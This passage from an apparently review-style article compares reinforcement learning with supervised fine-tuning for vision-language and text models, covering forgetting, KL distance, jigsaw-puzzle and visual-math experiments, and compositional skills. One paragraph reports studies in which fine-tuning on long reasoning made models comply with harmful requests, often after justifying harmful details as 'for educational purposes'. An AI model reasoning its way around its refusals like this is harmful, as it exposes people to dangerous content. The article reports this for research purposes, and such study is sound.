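Lu and colleagues conclude that RL's advantage "stems from its implicit focus on medium-difficulty samples". Their experiments support only the weaker claim that filtering is enough to bring SFT up to RL's level on these tests. Filtered SFT could match RL's accuracy for a different reason. Removing hard examples also removes the largest updates to the weights, so a lower learning rate or fewer steps might have closed some of the gap without any filter.

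SFT can also do harm when the training data contains almost no hard examples. Tan and colleagues' 7B model became less accurate at counting during answer-only SFT, although it could already answer nearly all the training questions. The harm may depend on how improbable the reference text is to the model, and hard photographs are one case where that text is improbable.

GRPO's filter does not apply directly to Chu and colleagues' experiments either, because they used PPO. PPO compares each score with a value function's prediction, so a hand that the model always fails stops producing updates only when the value function predicts the failure accurately. The card verifier also gives different penalties for different mistakes, so PPO can still learn from wrong answers.

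Evidence from text models is mixed. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* restricted SFT to the roughly 10,000 mathematics questions that the model had solved at least once during RL. Accuracy improved on general reasoning and stayed about the same on mathematics, even though the training set was smaller. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' result for easy and medium examples. But SFT improved further when the researchers added about 98,000 of the sampled answers that had wrong final results, so excluding failures from the training data is not always better.

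Chaudhry tested the filter explanation more directly, registering predictions before training. He compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own sampled answers that a verifier has marked correct. Both methods trained on the same 73 puzzles, each of which the starting model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. On new puzzles of the same kind, GRPO scored 77.8% and rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 66.9%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning had scored 69.6% when trained on the unfiltered set of 100 puzzles, so the filter did not help it, contrary to Chaudhry's prediction.

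This is good evidence that GRPO can have an advantage that the choice of examples doesn't explain. It is weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues' account of ImageNet. Rejection sampling trains only on answers the model wrote itself, so it never includes the improbable labels that seem to have hurt performance on ImageNet. It had also removed most of the hard examples before Chaudhry applied the filter. The comparison provides little evidence about transfer, because 20–55% of GRPO's answers on longer puzzles hit the length limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

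A direct test would force RL to learn from hard examples and check whether its OOD accuracy falls. When all eight answers to an example are wrong, one could be replaced with the reference answer. The reference would then get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so the example would produce an update. Existing methods already make hard examples usable, but they are meant to reduce wasted training data. *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* (2025) gives a multimodal model part of the reasoning for difficult examples, and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives a text model the opening of a reference solution. These hints also make the examples easier, so inserting the reference answer would be a cleaner test. If GRPO then lost as much accuracy on ImageNet-R as SFT does, the filter explanation would be much stronger. If GRPO kept its lead, something else would have to explain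 it, such as learning mostly from answers the model wrote itself.

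## Does learning from its own answers keep the model closer to what it already knew?

RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT trains it on reference text to which it may assign very low probability. RL may therefore change the model less and preserve more of its earlier skills, an idea we call the closeness hypothesis. Some of these skills, such as reading the card values stated in a prompt, matter on out-of-distribution tests.

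Two models can be equally good even if one is further from the original. In an invented example, a model must make 24 from a hand of four sixes. Both 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 and 6 × 6 − 6 − 6 work, but SFT uses only the sum as its reference answer, while RL rewards both formulas.

| Answer | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 | 40% | 98% | 49.5% |
| 6 × 6 − 6 − 6 | 40% | 1% | 49.5% |
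| A wrong formula | 20% | 1% | 1% |

Both trained models solve the hand 99% of the time. The KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, which is the sum of $\pi_0 \ln(\pi_0/\pi)$ over all answers, is 0.43 after RL and 1.72 after SFT. The SFT value is higher mostly because SFT has nearly eliminated one correct answer that the original model often gave.

### Distance and forgetting

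Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this distance predicts how much a model forgets. They average it over prompts $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter text model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, trying many settings for both SFT and GRPO. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The researchers also trained OpenVLA, a robot model that works from camera images and written commands, to pick up a can. It kept more of its ability to open and close drawers after RL than after SFT.

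In the text models, the divergence explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, where the researchers could run far more experiments, it explained 96%. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. These are correlations, but two further experiments directly changed the suspected cause.

One experiment used the small classifier, which had to tell even digits from odd ones and could answer with any digit of the correct parity. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its original outputs and used them for SFT. The classifier forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT can therefore preserve old skills if its reference answers are close enough to the model's own outputs.

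In the other experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test whether RL's advantage comes from training the model on its own answers or from penalizing wrong ones. Lai and colleagues, in concurrent work, had attributed the advantage to penalizing wrong answers.

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
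| Reinforcement of correct answers only | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Another model | No | High |

The source of the answers affected how well the model kept its old skills, but the wrong answers made little difference. SimPO and SFT also use different loss functions, which may have affected the comparison. Wrong answers may still help a model learn the new task, as they seemed to in Chaudhry's puzzles.

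The researchers also offer a theoretical reason. With a right-or-wrong reward, the always-correct distribution nearest to the original model keeps that model's correct answers in their existing proportions, which would be half and half for the four sixes. The proof measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the trained model to the original. Under idealized conditions, RL converges to the nearest always-correct solution. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of a particular run.

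Unrelated benchmarks also test something different from a changed card rule. Staying close to the original model can only help it keep abilities it already had. Llama's accuracy under the new rule rose at first during Jin and colleagues' SFT run, so the model had to move away from the original to do well.

### Learning jigsaw puzzles

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, tested forgetting in VLMs. They cut photographs into nine tiles, shuffled them and asked Qwen2.5-VL for the order that restores the picture. The original 3B and 7B models solved none of the 100 test puzzles. GPT-4o and the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL also solved none, and placed about one tile in nine correctly, as expected from guessing.

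RL could still begin to improve the models because the reward gave partial credit for correctly placed tiles. After 27,360 steps of GRPO, the 3B model solved 66% of the puzzles and the 7B model solved 75%. So RL can gradually teach a model to give answers that it almost never gave before training.

The researchers then compared RL with SFT on four kinds of answer:

- the correct order alone
- reasoning by GPT-4o, which had seen the correct order, followed by that order
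- reasoning and answers from the finished RL model, limited to puzzles it had solved
- reasoning from a model early in RL, which solved fewer than 5% of puzzles, followed by the correct order

RefCOCO tests grounding, and DocVQA tests question answering on scanned documents. MMStar is a multiple-choice test of visual reasoning, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. All scores are out of 100.

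| Model | Training | Puzzles | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMStar | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 0 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 56.2 | 86.9 |
| 3B | RL | 66 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 55.8 | 86.5 |
| 3B | SFT, order alone | 53 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 49.2 | 85.9 |
| 3B | SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 70 | 74.2 | 90.3 | 51.7 | 69.4 |
| 3B | SFT, finished RL model | 70 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 52.2 | 85.4 |
| 3B | SFT, early RL model | 84 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 52.4 | 88.2 |
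| 7B | None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 62.8 | 86.2 |
| 7B | RL | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| 7B | SFT, order alone | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| 7B | SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 59.1 | 74.1 |
| 7B | SFT, finished RL model | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 60.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B | SFT, early RL model | 79 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 60.6 | 84.9 |

RL preserved nearly everything the model already knew, but the RL results alone don't show why. The RL runs used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and a KL penalty, either of which could have limited forgetting. Long runs became unstable as the KL divergence grew sharply, so Zhang and colleagues reset the reference model every two passes through the data. After the first reset, the penalty no longer tied the model to its original version.

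### The same loss with different answers

The SFT rows are a better test of the hypothesis because they share a loss function and learning rate and differ only in the training text. Training the 7B model on the finished RL model's reasoning instead of GPT-4o's raised its final RefCOCO score from 52.5 to 81.4, and it solved slightly more puzzles. The 3B model's RefCOCO score rose from 74.2 to 84.6. This is the most direct causal evidence from VLMs that the source of the answers affects forgetting.

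The difference in training length could also matter. The runs on GPT-4o's reasoning lasted 4,100 steps, while those on the RL model's answers lasted 2,670 steps for the 3B model and 3,000 for the 7B model. However, the RL model's answers also led to better RefCOCO scores when both runs lasted 300 steps at twice the learning rate. The 3B model's score fell to 0.2 after training on GPT-4o's reasoning and to 80.5 after training on the RL model's. The 7B model scored 62.0 and 70.2, respectively.

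The other difference is that the finished RL model's data included answers only for the roughly 65% of training puzzles it had solved. This filter may have left out the hardest puzzles, as Lu and colleagues' filter did for photographs, and that could be why the data preserved old skills. The data from early in RL is evidence against this explanation. It preserved old skills at least about as well as the filtered data did, and its training runs lasted as long as those on GPT-4o's reasoning, which suggests that they used the whole set of puzzles.

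The reasoning in the early data came from a model that almost always failed, and the researchers attached the correct order afterwards, so the reasoning rarely led to the answer. Yet the 3B model trained on it solved 84% of the puzzles. Familiar wording may have mattered more for keeping old skills than sound reasoning did. GPT-4o's reasoning was probably an unusually awkward alternative, because it was instructed to write one cautious paragraph of planning notes that did not commit to a solution. Reasoning from another model in a more natural style might do less harm.

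Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics with text models, and there the loss was in instruction following. The 7B model scored 80.6 on IFEval before this training. It scored 80.5 after RL and 80.0 after SFT on an RL model's answers, but 64.4 after SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning and 57.2 after SFT on answers alone.

SFT on an RL model's answers takes little compute only if someone has already run the RL. For the 7B jigsaw model, RL took 2,200 GPU-hours and SFT took between 4 and 11.5. Collecting the model's reasoning early in RL reduces the total compute, because it needs only about a fifth of the RL steps.

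### Lost skills or the wrong format?

Some of the forgetting consisted of answering old questions in the new format. On grounding questions, the model trained on the bare order often wrote a list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of a labelled box. The 7B model scored 0.0 on MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score well above zero, so it must have stopped giving answers that the scoring program accepted.

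Damage to the vision encoder is unlikely to explain these failures. After SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning, the 7B model lost 37.5 points on RefCOCO but only 2.3 on DocVQA. A badly damaged encoder should have lowered the DocVQA score much more, because the model has to read small print in scanned documents. The model more likely lost some of its ability to connect a phrase with a location, or to write that location correctly.

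This evidence is indirect because it comes from the model's answers, not the encoder's features. Chu and colleagues measured better card recognition after RL, but they trained the encoder, the adapter and the language model together, so their result doesn't show which part was responsible. One way to separate the parts would be to swap the encoders of the RL and SFT models and measure recognition again.

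### Why familiar text might interfere less

To explain their results, Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of a text. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Under the original model, the RL model's reasoning had lower perplexity than GPT-4o's.

They connect perplexity to forgetting through the effect of one training step. Suppose the model takes a small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to make text $u$ more likely. The log-probability of another text $v$ then changes by about

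$$\Delta \log \pi(v) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(u)$$

Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same result. So if training on the old skill $v$ during pretraining made the puzzle reasoning $u$ more likely, training on $u$ should now help $v$, or at least do it little harm.

The symmetry holds for small steps, but the rest of the argument is less certain. A text can be probable because it is fluent English, even if it has nothing to do with locating objects. The researchers also directly estimated how strongly the training data interfered with grounding. For the 3B model, the estimated interference was generally lower for GPT-4o's reasoning, yet that reasoning caused more forgetting. They attribute the mismatch to perplexity. Perplexity is a plausible correlate of forgetting, but the experiments that changed the training text are much better evidence.

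### Penalizing drift during SFT

If distance from the original model causes the failures on changed rules, SFT should improve when something holds it back. Lin and colleagues tested this in text-only Sokoban and the card game. They added one of two penalties to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\, \|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|_2^2$$

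The KL penalty limits changes in the model's output probabilities on the demonstrations, and the weight penalty limits changes in its weights. The table gives Sokoban success rates in percent, averaged over three sets of new command names and three kinds of harder puzzle.

| SFT on answers | Qwen, ID | Qwen, renamed | Qwen, harder | Llama, ID | Llama, renamed | Llama, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
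| No penalty | 99 | 0 | 38 | 92 | 0 | 20 |
| KL penalty, α = 0.5 | 95 | 0 | 36 | 78 | 43 | 17 |
| Weight penalty, α = 0.1 | 98 | 28 | 32 | 81 | 44 | 19 |
| Weight penalty, α = 0.5 | 84 | 36 | 22 | 77 | 59 | 21 |
| Varied names, no penalty | 91 | 88 | 32 | 91 | 88 | 26 |

(For the two weaker KL penalties, the paper prints identical rows for Llama and Qwen, probably through a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

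The weight penalty clearly helped both models follow new command names. Lin and colleagues changed the penalty and kept the demonstrations the same, so this is causal evidence that limiting drift can preserve instruction following. But even the best penalty helped much less than varying the names in the training prompts. The comparison slightly favours varied names, because those runs lasted up to 15 passes through the data and the penalized runs lasted five. Still, ten more passes with a fixed prompt seem unlikely to close gaps of 29 and 52 points.

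In the card game, a penalty was only a limited remedy. With a weak weight penalty ($\alpha = 0.01$), Llama's score in the fake environment, where only the old card values count, fell from 68% to 0%. It had stopped relying on the old values, but it solved only 17% of hands with face cards at 5, compared with 64% after training on varied rules. Its accuracy under the training rule also fell from 71% to 56%, so the penalty worked partly by keeping the model from learning the game as well. For Qwen, which had not relied on the old values, every weight penalty lowered accuracy with face cards at 5.

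With a penalty, SFT must trade off matching the reference answers against staying close to the original model. RL has less of this conflict because its training answers already come from the model. In Sokoban, penalizing weight changes usually worked better than penalizing KL divergence. This fits somewhat poorly with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than weight changes did. However, the two penalties' $\alpha$ values have different units, so equal numbers don't mean equally strong penalties.

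### Hands with several right answers

Jin and colleagues suggest a more specific reason imitation does harm on the card game. When a hand has several solutions, as with the four sixes, SFT makes those missing from the reference less likely, while an outcome reward gives every solution full reward. Over thousands of hands, SFT could make the model less likely to use formulas it would need under a new rule.

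No experiment in their paper isolates this effect. The best related evidence comes from *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, in which SFT improved when it had as many correct answers as RL. Restricting the card game to hands with exactly one solution would be a more direct test. If Jin and colleagues are right, RL's advantage should shrink on those hands.

The idea can't explain all of the forgetting, though, because forgetting also occurs when the model has little or no choice among correct answers. In street navigation, usually only one action is correct at each step, and in the matrix-rank task, the answer is a single number. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy on changed versions of both tasks also peaked during SFT and then declined.

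### Rotations in the weight matrices

Jin and colleagues also looked for traces of forgetting inside the models. Any weight matrix can be split into three parts:

$$W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$, called singular vectors, are directions in the matrix's input and output. The singular values in $\Sigma$ set how strongly the matrix passes a signal from each input direction to the matching output direction. Fine-tuning could change the singular values or rotate the singular vectors. It barely changed the singular values, and restoring the earlier ones had a negligible effect on accuracy.

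Replacing the last SFT checkpoint's singular vectors with those from the earlier, best checkpoint had a large effect on Llama. Its accuracy under the new rule recovered, and its accuracy on familiar hands fell. Qwen's accuracy under the new rule changed less.

Restoring the singular vectors is an intervention, but part of its result is almost certain in advance. If the singular values have hardly changed, restoring all the vectors nearly recreates the earlier matrices, so the model should behave like the earlier checkpoint. Restoring only some of them is more informative. Llama's recovery came mainly from the first ten and last five layers, which suggests that the middle layers contributed less to the forgetting.

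A further experiment tried to prevent the rotations. From each SFT gradient $G$, Jin and colleagues removed the parts that act on the $k$ strongest directions:

$$\widetilde{G} = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,G\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top})$$

The table averages the last five checkpoints of ordinary and protected SFT on the card game.

| Training | Familiar hands | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 69.0% | 5.7% |
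| Protected SFT | 71.0% | 8.5% |

Protection did not reduce accuracy on familiar hands and probably helped a little under the new rule. The gain was less than 3 points, or about seven of the 234 test hands. Both runs had scored more than 15% at their first checkpoint, so most of the loss remained. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen directions would show whether the benefit depends on protecting the strongest ones or whether any restriction on the updates would help.

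The amount of rotation doesn't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones either. Jin and colleagues plot the angles for only one matrix, where the curves for the last SFT checkpoint and the RL model overlap, even though RL had recovered accuracy under the new rule. They say they could not identify how the two rotation patterns differ.

Their plot of the models' internal activations is also hard to reconcile with a simple return to an earlier state. After RL, the activations were slightly farther from those of the best SFT checkpoint than before. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it could miss a return toward that checkpoint. But if the plot is accurate, RL regained the lost accuracy by moving the model to a new state.

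## Where does the advantage disappear or reverse?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on its own answers, which helps it keep its old skills but should put it at a disadvantage when a test requires a skill it hardly has. SFT can teach such a skill by training the model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers have tried this most often in visual mathematics, where the model learns to imitate the stronger model's long solutions.

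### Visual mathematics with a teacher

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on illustrated school problems from MMK12. A much larger model, GLM-4.5, wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept 6,800 with correct answers. They used 400 of these to prepare each model and the other 6,400 for the main training. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, counting only multiple-choice questions.

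| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 48.53 | 53.88 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 47.57 | 53.20 |
| GRPO | 48.10 | 53.12 |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions, medium difficulty only | 50.12 | 55.32 |

(The paper's table labels both models 7B, but its text identifies the first as the 3B model.)

SFT and GRPO score almost the same. SFT leads by 0.4 points with the 3B model and 0.8 with the 7B model, and GRPO does better on two of the six benchmarks at both sizes. Only the filtered version of SFT clearly beats GRPO, by about 2 points.

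The first two rows use the same loss, so comparing them helps show what the teacher contributed. Training on the teacher's solutions instead of the student's own correct ones added about 1.0 point for the 3B model and 0.7 for the 7B model. Some of that gain may come from problems the student never solved, which can't appear among its own correct solutions. SFT on the student's own correct solutions did about as well as GRPO, which also learns only from the model's own attempts.

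SFT and RL therefore differ here in the information they receive as well as in how they use it. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so eight sampled answers give the model at most eight bits about a problem. A teacher's solution also contains the order of the steps and the facts each step needs. SFT had a similar advantage in Lin and colleagues' card-game experiment, because its demonstrations came from a teacher already trained on the game with RL.

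### Teachers that make the student worse

A stronger teacher model doesn't necessarily produce a better student. In *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the student learned to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images and worked from GPT-4o's descriptions of them. Before training, GPT-3.5 removed phrases that mentioned the descriptions, and another model checked the answers.

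Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 31.8 over six mathematics benchmarks before training. SFT lowered the average to 21.6 with 25,000 examples and to 12.7 with 126,000, while GRPO without SFT raised it to 35.4.

The choice of examples may have made this worse. Chen, Tu and colleagues selected the 25,000 examples with the highest perplexity because they expected harder examples to teach more. Under the closeness hypothesis, text to which the model assigns such low probability should do the most damage. But training on the full set of 126,000, which also included more probable examples, lowered scores further, so the selection can't explain the whole loss. Some of the loss may also come from format. After training on the full set, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost up to 97.9% of their scores on two benchmarks, which is hard to explain by worse mathematics alone.

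Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, found that SFT did better than RL in some cases, although RL did better on average. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on five benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning.

| Training | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.3 |
| SFT, text problems solved by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,000 | 48.7 |
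| SFT, the same problems solved by DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 52.5 |
| SFT, visual problems | 34,000 | 51.4 |
| GRPO, the same visual problems | 34,000 | 55.1 |

Changing the teacher while keeping the same questions changed the average by 3.8 points, slightly more than the 3.7-point gap between SFT and GRPO on the visual problems. The best SFT run used no images. The student itself wrote the solutions to the visual problems, after training on DeepSeek-R1's text solutions, so they contained little that was new to it.

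RL's lead also depended on the training setup. Without the KL penalty, RL's average fell from 55.1 to 52.9, and without the easiest training questions it fell to 52.8. Both are close to the 52.5 from SFT on 1,000 text problems. The easy questions probably help through the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the answers it already gets right.

Lu and colleagues' GRPO runs may have had less of this protection. They used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for mathematics, compared with 0.005 here, and trained their models on 400 of the teacher's solutions before running GRPO. The two studies also used different benchmarks and training questions and trained different weights, so it remains uncertain why their results differ.

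### Easy and hard questions

Chen, Yu and colleagues had the original model answer every benchmark question 16 times and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by its success rate. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest level but improved it more than RL did on the hardest one or two levels. RL's gains were steadier across all levels. On MathVision, the benchmark with the lowest scores, SFT scored slightly higher than RL, 29.7 to 29.0.

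This pattern fits the idea that a teacher helps most on problems the student can't solve, but the way the questions were sorted can also produce much of it. Suppose two models each solve half of a benchmark, but not the same half. If the questions the first model solves are labeled easy, the second model will look worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, even though the two are equally good. SFT changed the model's answers far more than RL did, making them over ten times as long, so its results were more susceptible to this effect. Sorting the questions by a third model's success rate would make the comparison fairer.

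The length of the SFT model's answers is itself a disadvantage. Across the MathVision questions, the SFT model wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the RL model never did. Many questions on these benchmarks only require reading a value from a picture, and there the extra text gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

### Does SFT before RL help or harm?

Chen, Yu and colleagues tried five ways of combining SFT and RL, and none beat RL alone on average, although a combination should have the strengths of both if SFT is better on hard questions and RL on easy ones.

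| Combination | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| SFT on questions the model always fails, RL on the rest | 53.6 |
| SFT on a mixture of the RL model's answers and long reasoning | 54.0 |
| Averaging the weights of the SFT and RL models | 54.3 |
| RL with openings of reference solutions, gradually removed | 54.9 |
| RL alone | 55.1 |

The second row nearly tests Lu and colleagues' claim that RL transfers well because it skips the hardest examples. When the model also learned from those examples, its average fell by 1.5 points, as expected if the claim is true. But the reference solutions were much longer than the model's usual answers, so either the difficulty of the examples or the style of the solutions could have caused the drop. RL with openings of reference solutions also used the hard questions, and its average fell by only 0.2 points.

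RL after SFT did no better than SFT alone, even when the researchers cut the SFT stage to a single pass through the data. Chen, Tu and colleagues found that SFT before RL gave worse results than RL alone. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 28.8 before training, 32.5 after GRPO, and 19.8 after SFT on 25,000 examples followed by GRPO. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, even 5,000 SFT examples lowered the final result. During RL, the reward of a model that had trained on 10,000 SFT examples rose from about 0.20 to about 0.35, while that of the model without SFT rose from about 0.05 to about 0.5. SFT seems to have limited what the model could explore during RL.

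SFT before RL helped Llama-3.2 on the card game and Tan and colleagues' 2B model on spatial transformation, but those models almost never earned a reward without it. The Qwen models could already solve a fair share of the mathematics problems, so SFT could teach them less and could damage more of their existing ability. The quality of the demonstrations probably matters too, but a developer can at least easily measure how often a model succeeds before SFT, by sampling some answers and counting the correct ones.

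### Long reasoning needs long training

SFT might do better in visual mathematics with a stronger model or more training. Ren and colleagues studied both factors in text models. After one pass through 20,000 long mathematics solutions, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all on other tasks. As training continued to eight passes, accuracy on several of those other tasks recovered from an early dip and rose above its starting level.

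More steps alone don't explain the recovery. The researchers compared three schedules of 640 steps each. The table gives each schedule's scores, in percent, on mathematics (AIME24), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA-Diamond) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Training | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 examples, 1 pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
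| 2,500 examples, 8 passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 examples, 8 passes, larger batches | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Eight passes through 2,500 examples beat one pass through 20,000 on all four tests, with the same number of steps and the same batch size. The IFEval score for instruction following had fallen by 4.4 points after one pass, but ended the longest run 4.7 points above its starting level. Stopping after one pass would therefore have suggested that SFT harms instruction following.

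This is almost the reverse of what Jin and colleagues saw in the card game, where accuracy under the new rule rose early and then declined. Their reference answers were short and always used the same card values, so the model soon had little left to learn except the fixed rule. Long solutions take longer to learn, but a model can still be overtrained on them. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, accuracy fell on most tests, including mathematics.

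The recovery also depended on the data and the model. It was weak or absent with the human-written solutions and with the 1.7B model. Answers became very long early in training and then shortened as accuracy recovered, but the smaller models kept producing long answers. The visual SFT model whose answers were ten times the usual length may have been stuck at that early stage. If so, a larger VLM might benefit more from the same demonstrations.

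Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 14B model, with the same questions, batch size and number of updates as for SFT. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, including the three outside mathematics, while results on general abilities were mixed. This clearly reverses the advantage claimed for reinforcement fine-tuning, but the SFT model learned from a 32-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, and the two methods did not use equal computation. The researchers caution that GRPO is sensitive to the reward design and don't claim that SFT is generally better.

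The same SFT made the models less safe. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, three models complied much more often after training on long solutions. Training on the same questions and final solutions without the long reasoning reduced safety far less. In many answers, the model gave the harmful details after first justifying them, for instance by saying the information was for educational purposes. The researchers' detector found such justifications in 6.3% of the original model's answers, 31.0% after SFT without long reasoning and 67.3% after SFT with it. Learning to look for ways around obstacles may help a model solve mathematics problems but also weaken its refusals.

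This test compared kinds of SFT, so it doesn't show that RL would have been safer. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, GRPO without prior SFT also caused a large drop in a text model's safety score.

### Combining two skills

In the mathematics results, SFT catches up with RL. In other cases, RL stays ahead but neither method does well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, taught Qwen2.5-VL two separate skills and then tested it on questions that needed both. The skills were adding up the areas of several shapes and finding the shape nearest to a given one on a grid. In the combined question, the model had to find the total area of a shape and its nearest neighbour.

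The researchers trained on 4,000 examples of each skill and tested on 500 questions of each kind. They ran both SFT on written reasoning and GRPO without a KL penalty. All figures in the table are percentages, and the training and test questions use pictures unless marked otherwise in the row.

| Test | 3B, SFT | 3B, RL | 7B, SFT | 7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both skills, trained and tested in text | 0.6 | 93.0 | 2.2 | 81.2 |
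| Both skills | 2.2 | 17.4 | 7.2 | 31.2 |
| Largest area instead of total area | 1.8 | 95.8 | 1.4 | 95.0 |
| Farthest shape instead of nearest | 74.2 | 44.0 | 27.8 | 83.8 |
| Both skills, with the changed questions | 1.2 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 40.4 |
| Nearest shape, trained in text only | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

In text, RL nearly solved the combined task, but after SFT the models lost an ability they had before training, when they scored 49.4% and 46.4%. The SFT models had learned the separate text skills almost perfectly. A model that adds up all the areas whatever the question would fail the combined questions and the largest-area questions in this way.

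Training on written reasoning was not enough for SFT to transfer well here, although it had helped in Lin and colleagues' card game. The reasoning in this dataset follows fixed patterns (an area formula for one skill and a list of distances for the other), while Lin and colleagues' demonstrations probably varied more. Imitating a fixed pattern may teach a model little more than imitating answers alone.

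With pictures, the 7B model trained with RL scored 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on nearest shapes, but only 31.2% on questions that combined the two. If errors on the two skills were independent, it should have answered about 0.746 × 0.832 ≈ 62% of the combined questions correctly, so accumulated errors don't explain the whole drop. The pictures in the combined test could be larger, which may account for some of the gap.

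SFT beat RL in only one result in the table, leading by 30 points when the 3B model had to find the farthest shape. RL scored 44.0% on that task, but it had reached only 49.6% on finding the nearest shape, which it was trained to do. Its low score therefore reflects trouble learning the skill more than trouble transferring it.

Neither RL nor SFT transferred a skill from text to pictures. After training on text descriptions of the grid, the 7B model found the nearest shape in a picture about 5% of the time with RL and 4% with SFT. RL on final answers can't teach a model to read a picture of a grid if the training data contains no such pictures.

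Li and colleagues then changed what RL rewarded. The model had to describe the picture before reasoning about it, and it earned rewards for correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape. Together, the two changes raised the 7B model's score on the combined questions from 31.2% to 52.8%. The intermediate rewards alone gave 39.6%, while the description alone lowered the score to 28.0%. Splitting the training steps evenly between SFT and RL gave only 1.0%.

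### Greater distance, larger lead

RL's lead over SFT does not simply shrink as the test moves further from the training data. In *Exploring the Effect of Reinforcement Learning on Video Understanding*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025) introduced SEED-Bench-R1, a benchmark with tests at three levels of distance from the training data. The model watches a first-person video of someone doing a task and chooses the person's next action. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B on 6,000 questions about kitchen videos, using either GRPO or SFT on reasoning generated by Qwen2.5-VL models.

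| Test | Questions | Before training | SFT | RL | RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source of kitchen videos | 2,432 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 2.2 |
| New kitchens | 923 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 50.2 | 6.1 |
| New activities and places | 1,321 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 6.7 |

RL's lead over SFT was about three times as large on new activities as on familiar kitchens. The lead on familiar kitchens could be due to chance, but the lead on new activities is about three and a half times its standard error. SFT also improved accuracy on new activities, by 6.6 points, so these results don't suggest that it only memorized. All the questions have the same form and require much the same skill. RL seems to handle this kind of shift better than it handles new combinations of skills.

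The RL model's weakness was its written reasoning. In one example, the RL and SFT models made similar mistakes in their reasoning, but the RL model still chose the right answer. Chen, Ge and colleagues suggest that RL improved perception more than logic because the reward depended only on the final choice. They base this on printed examples and maps of the model's attention to the video, which are suggestive but don't measure how often this happens. If they are right, a correct answer from such a model is little evidence that its written reasoning is sound.

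### Misleading text beside the image

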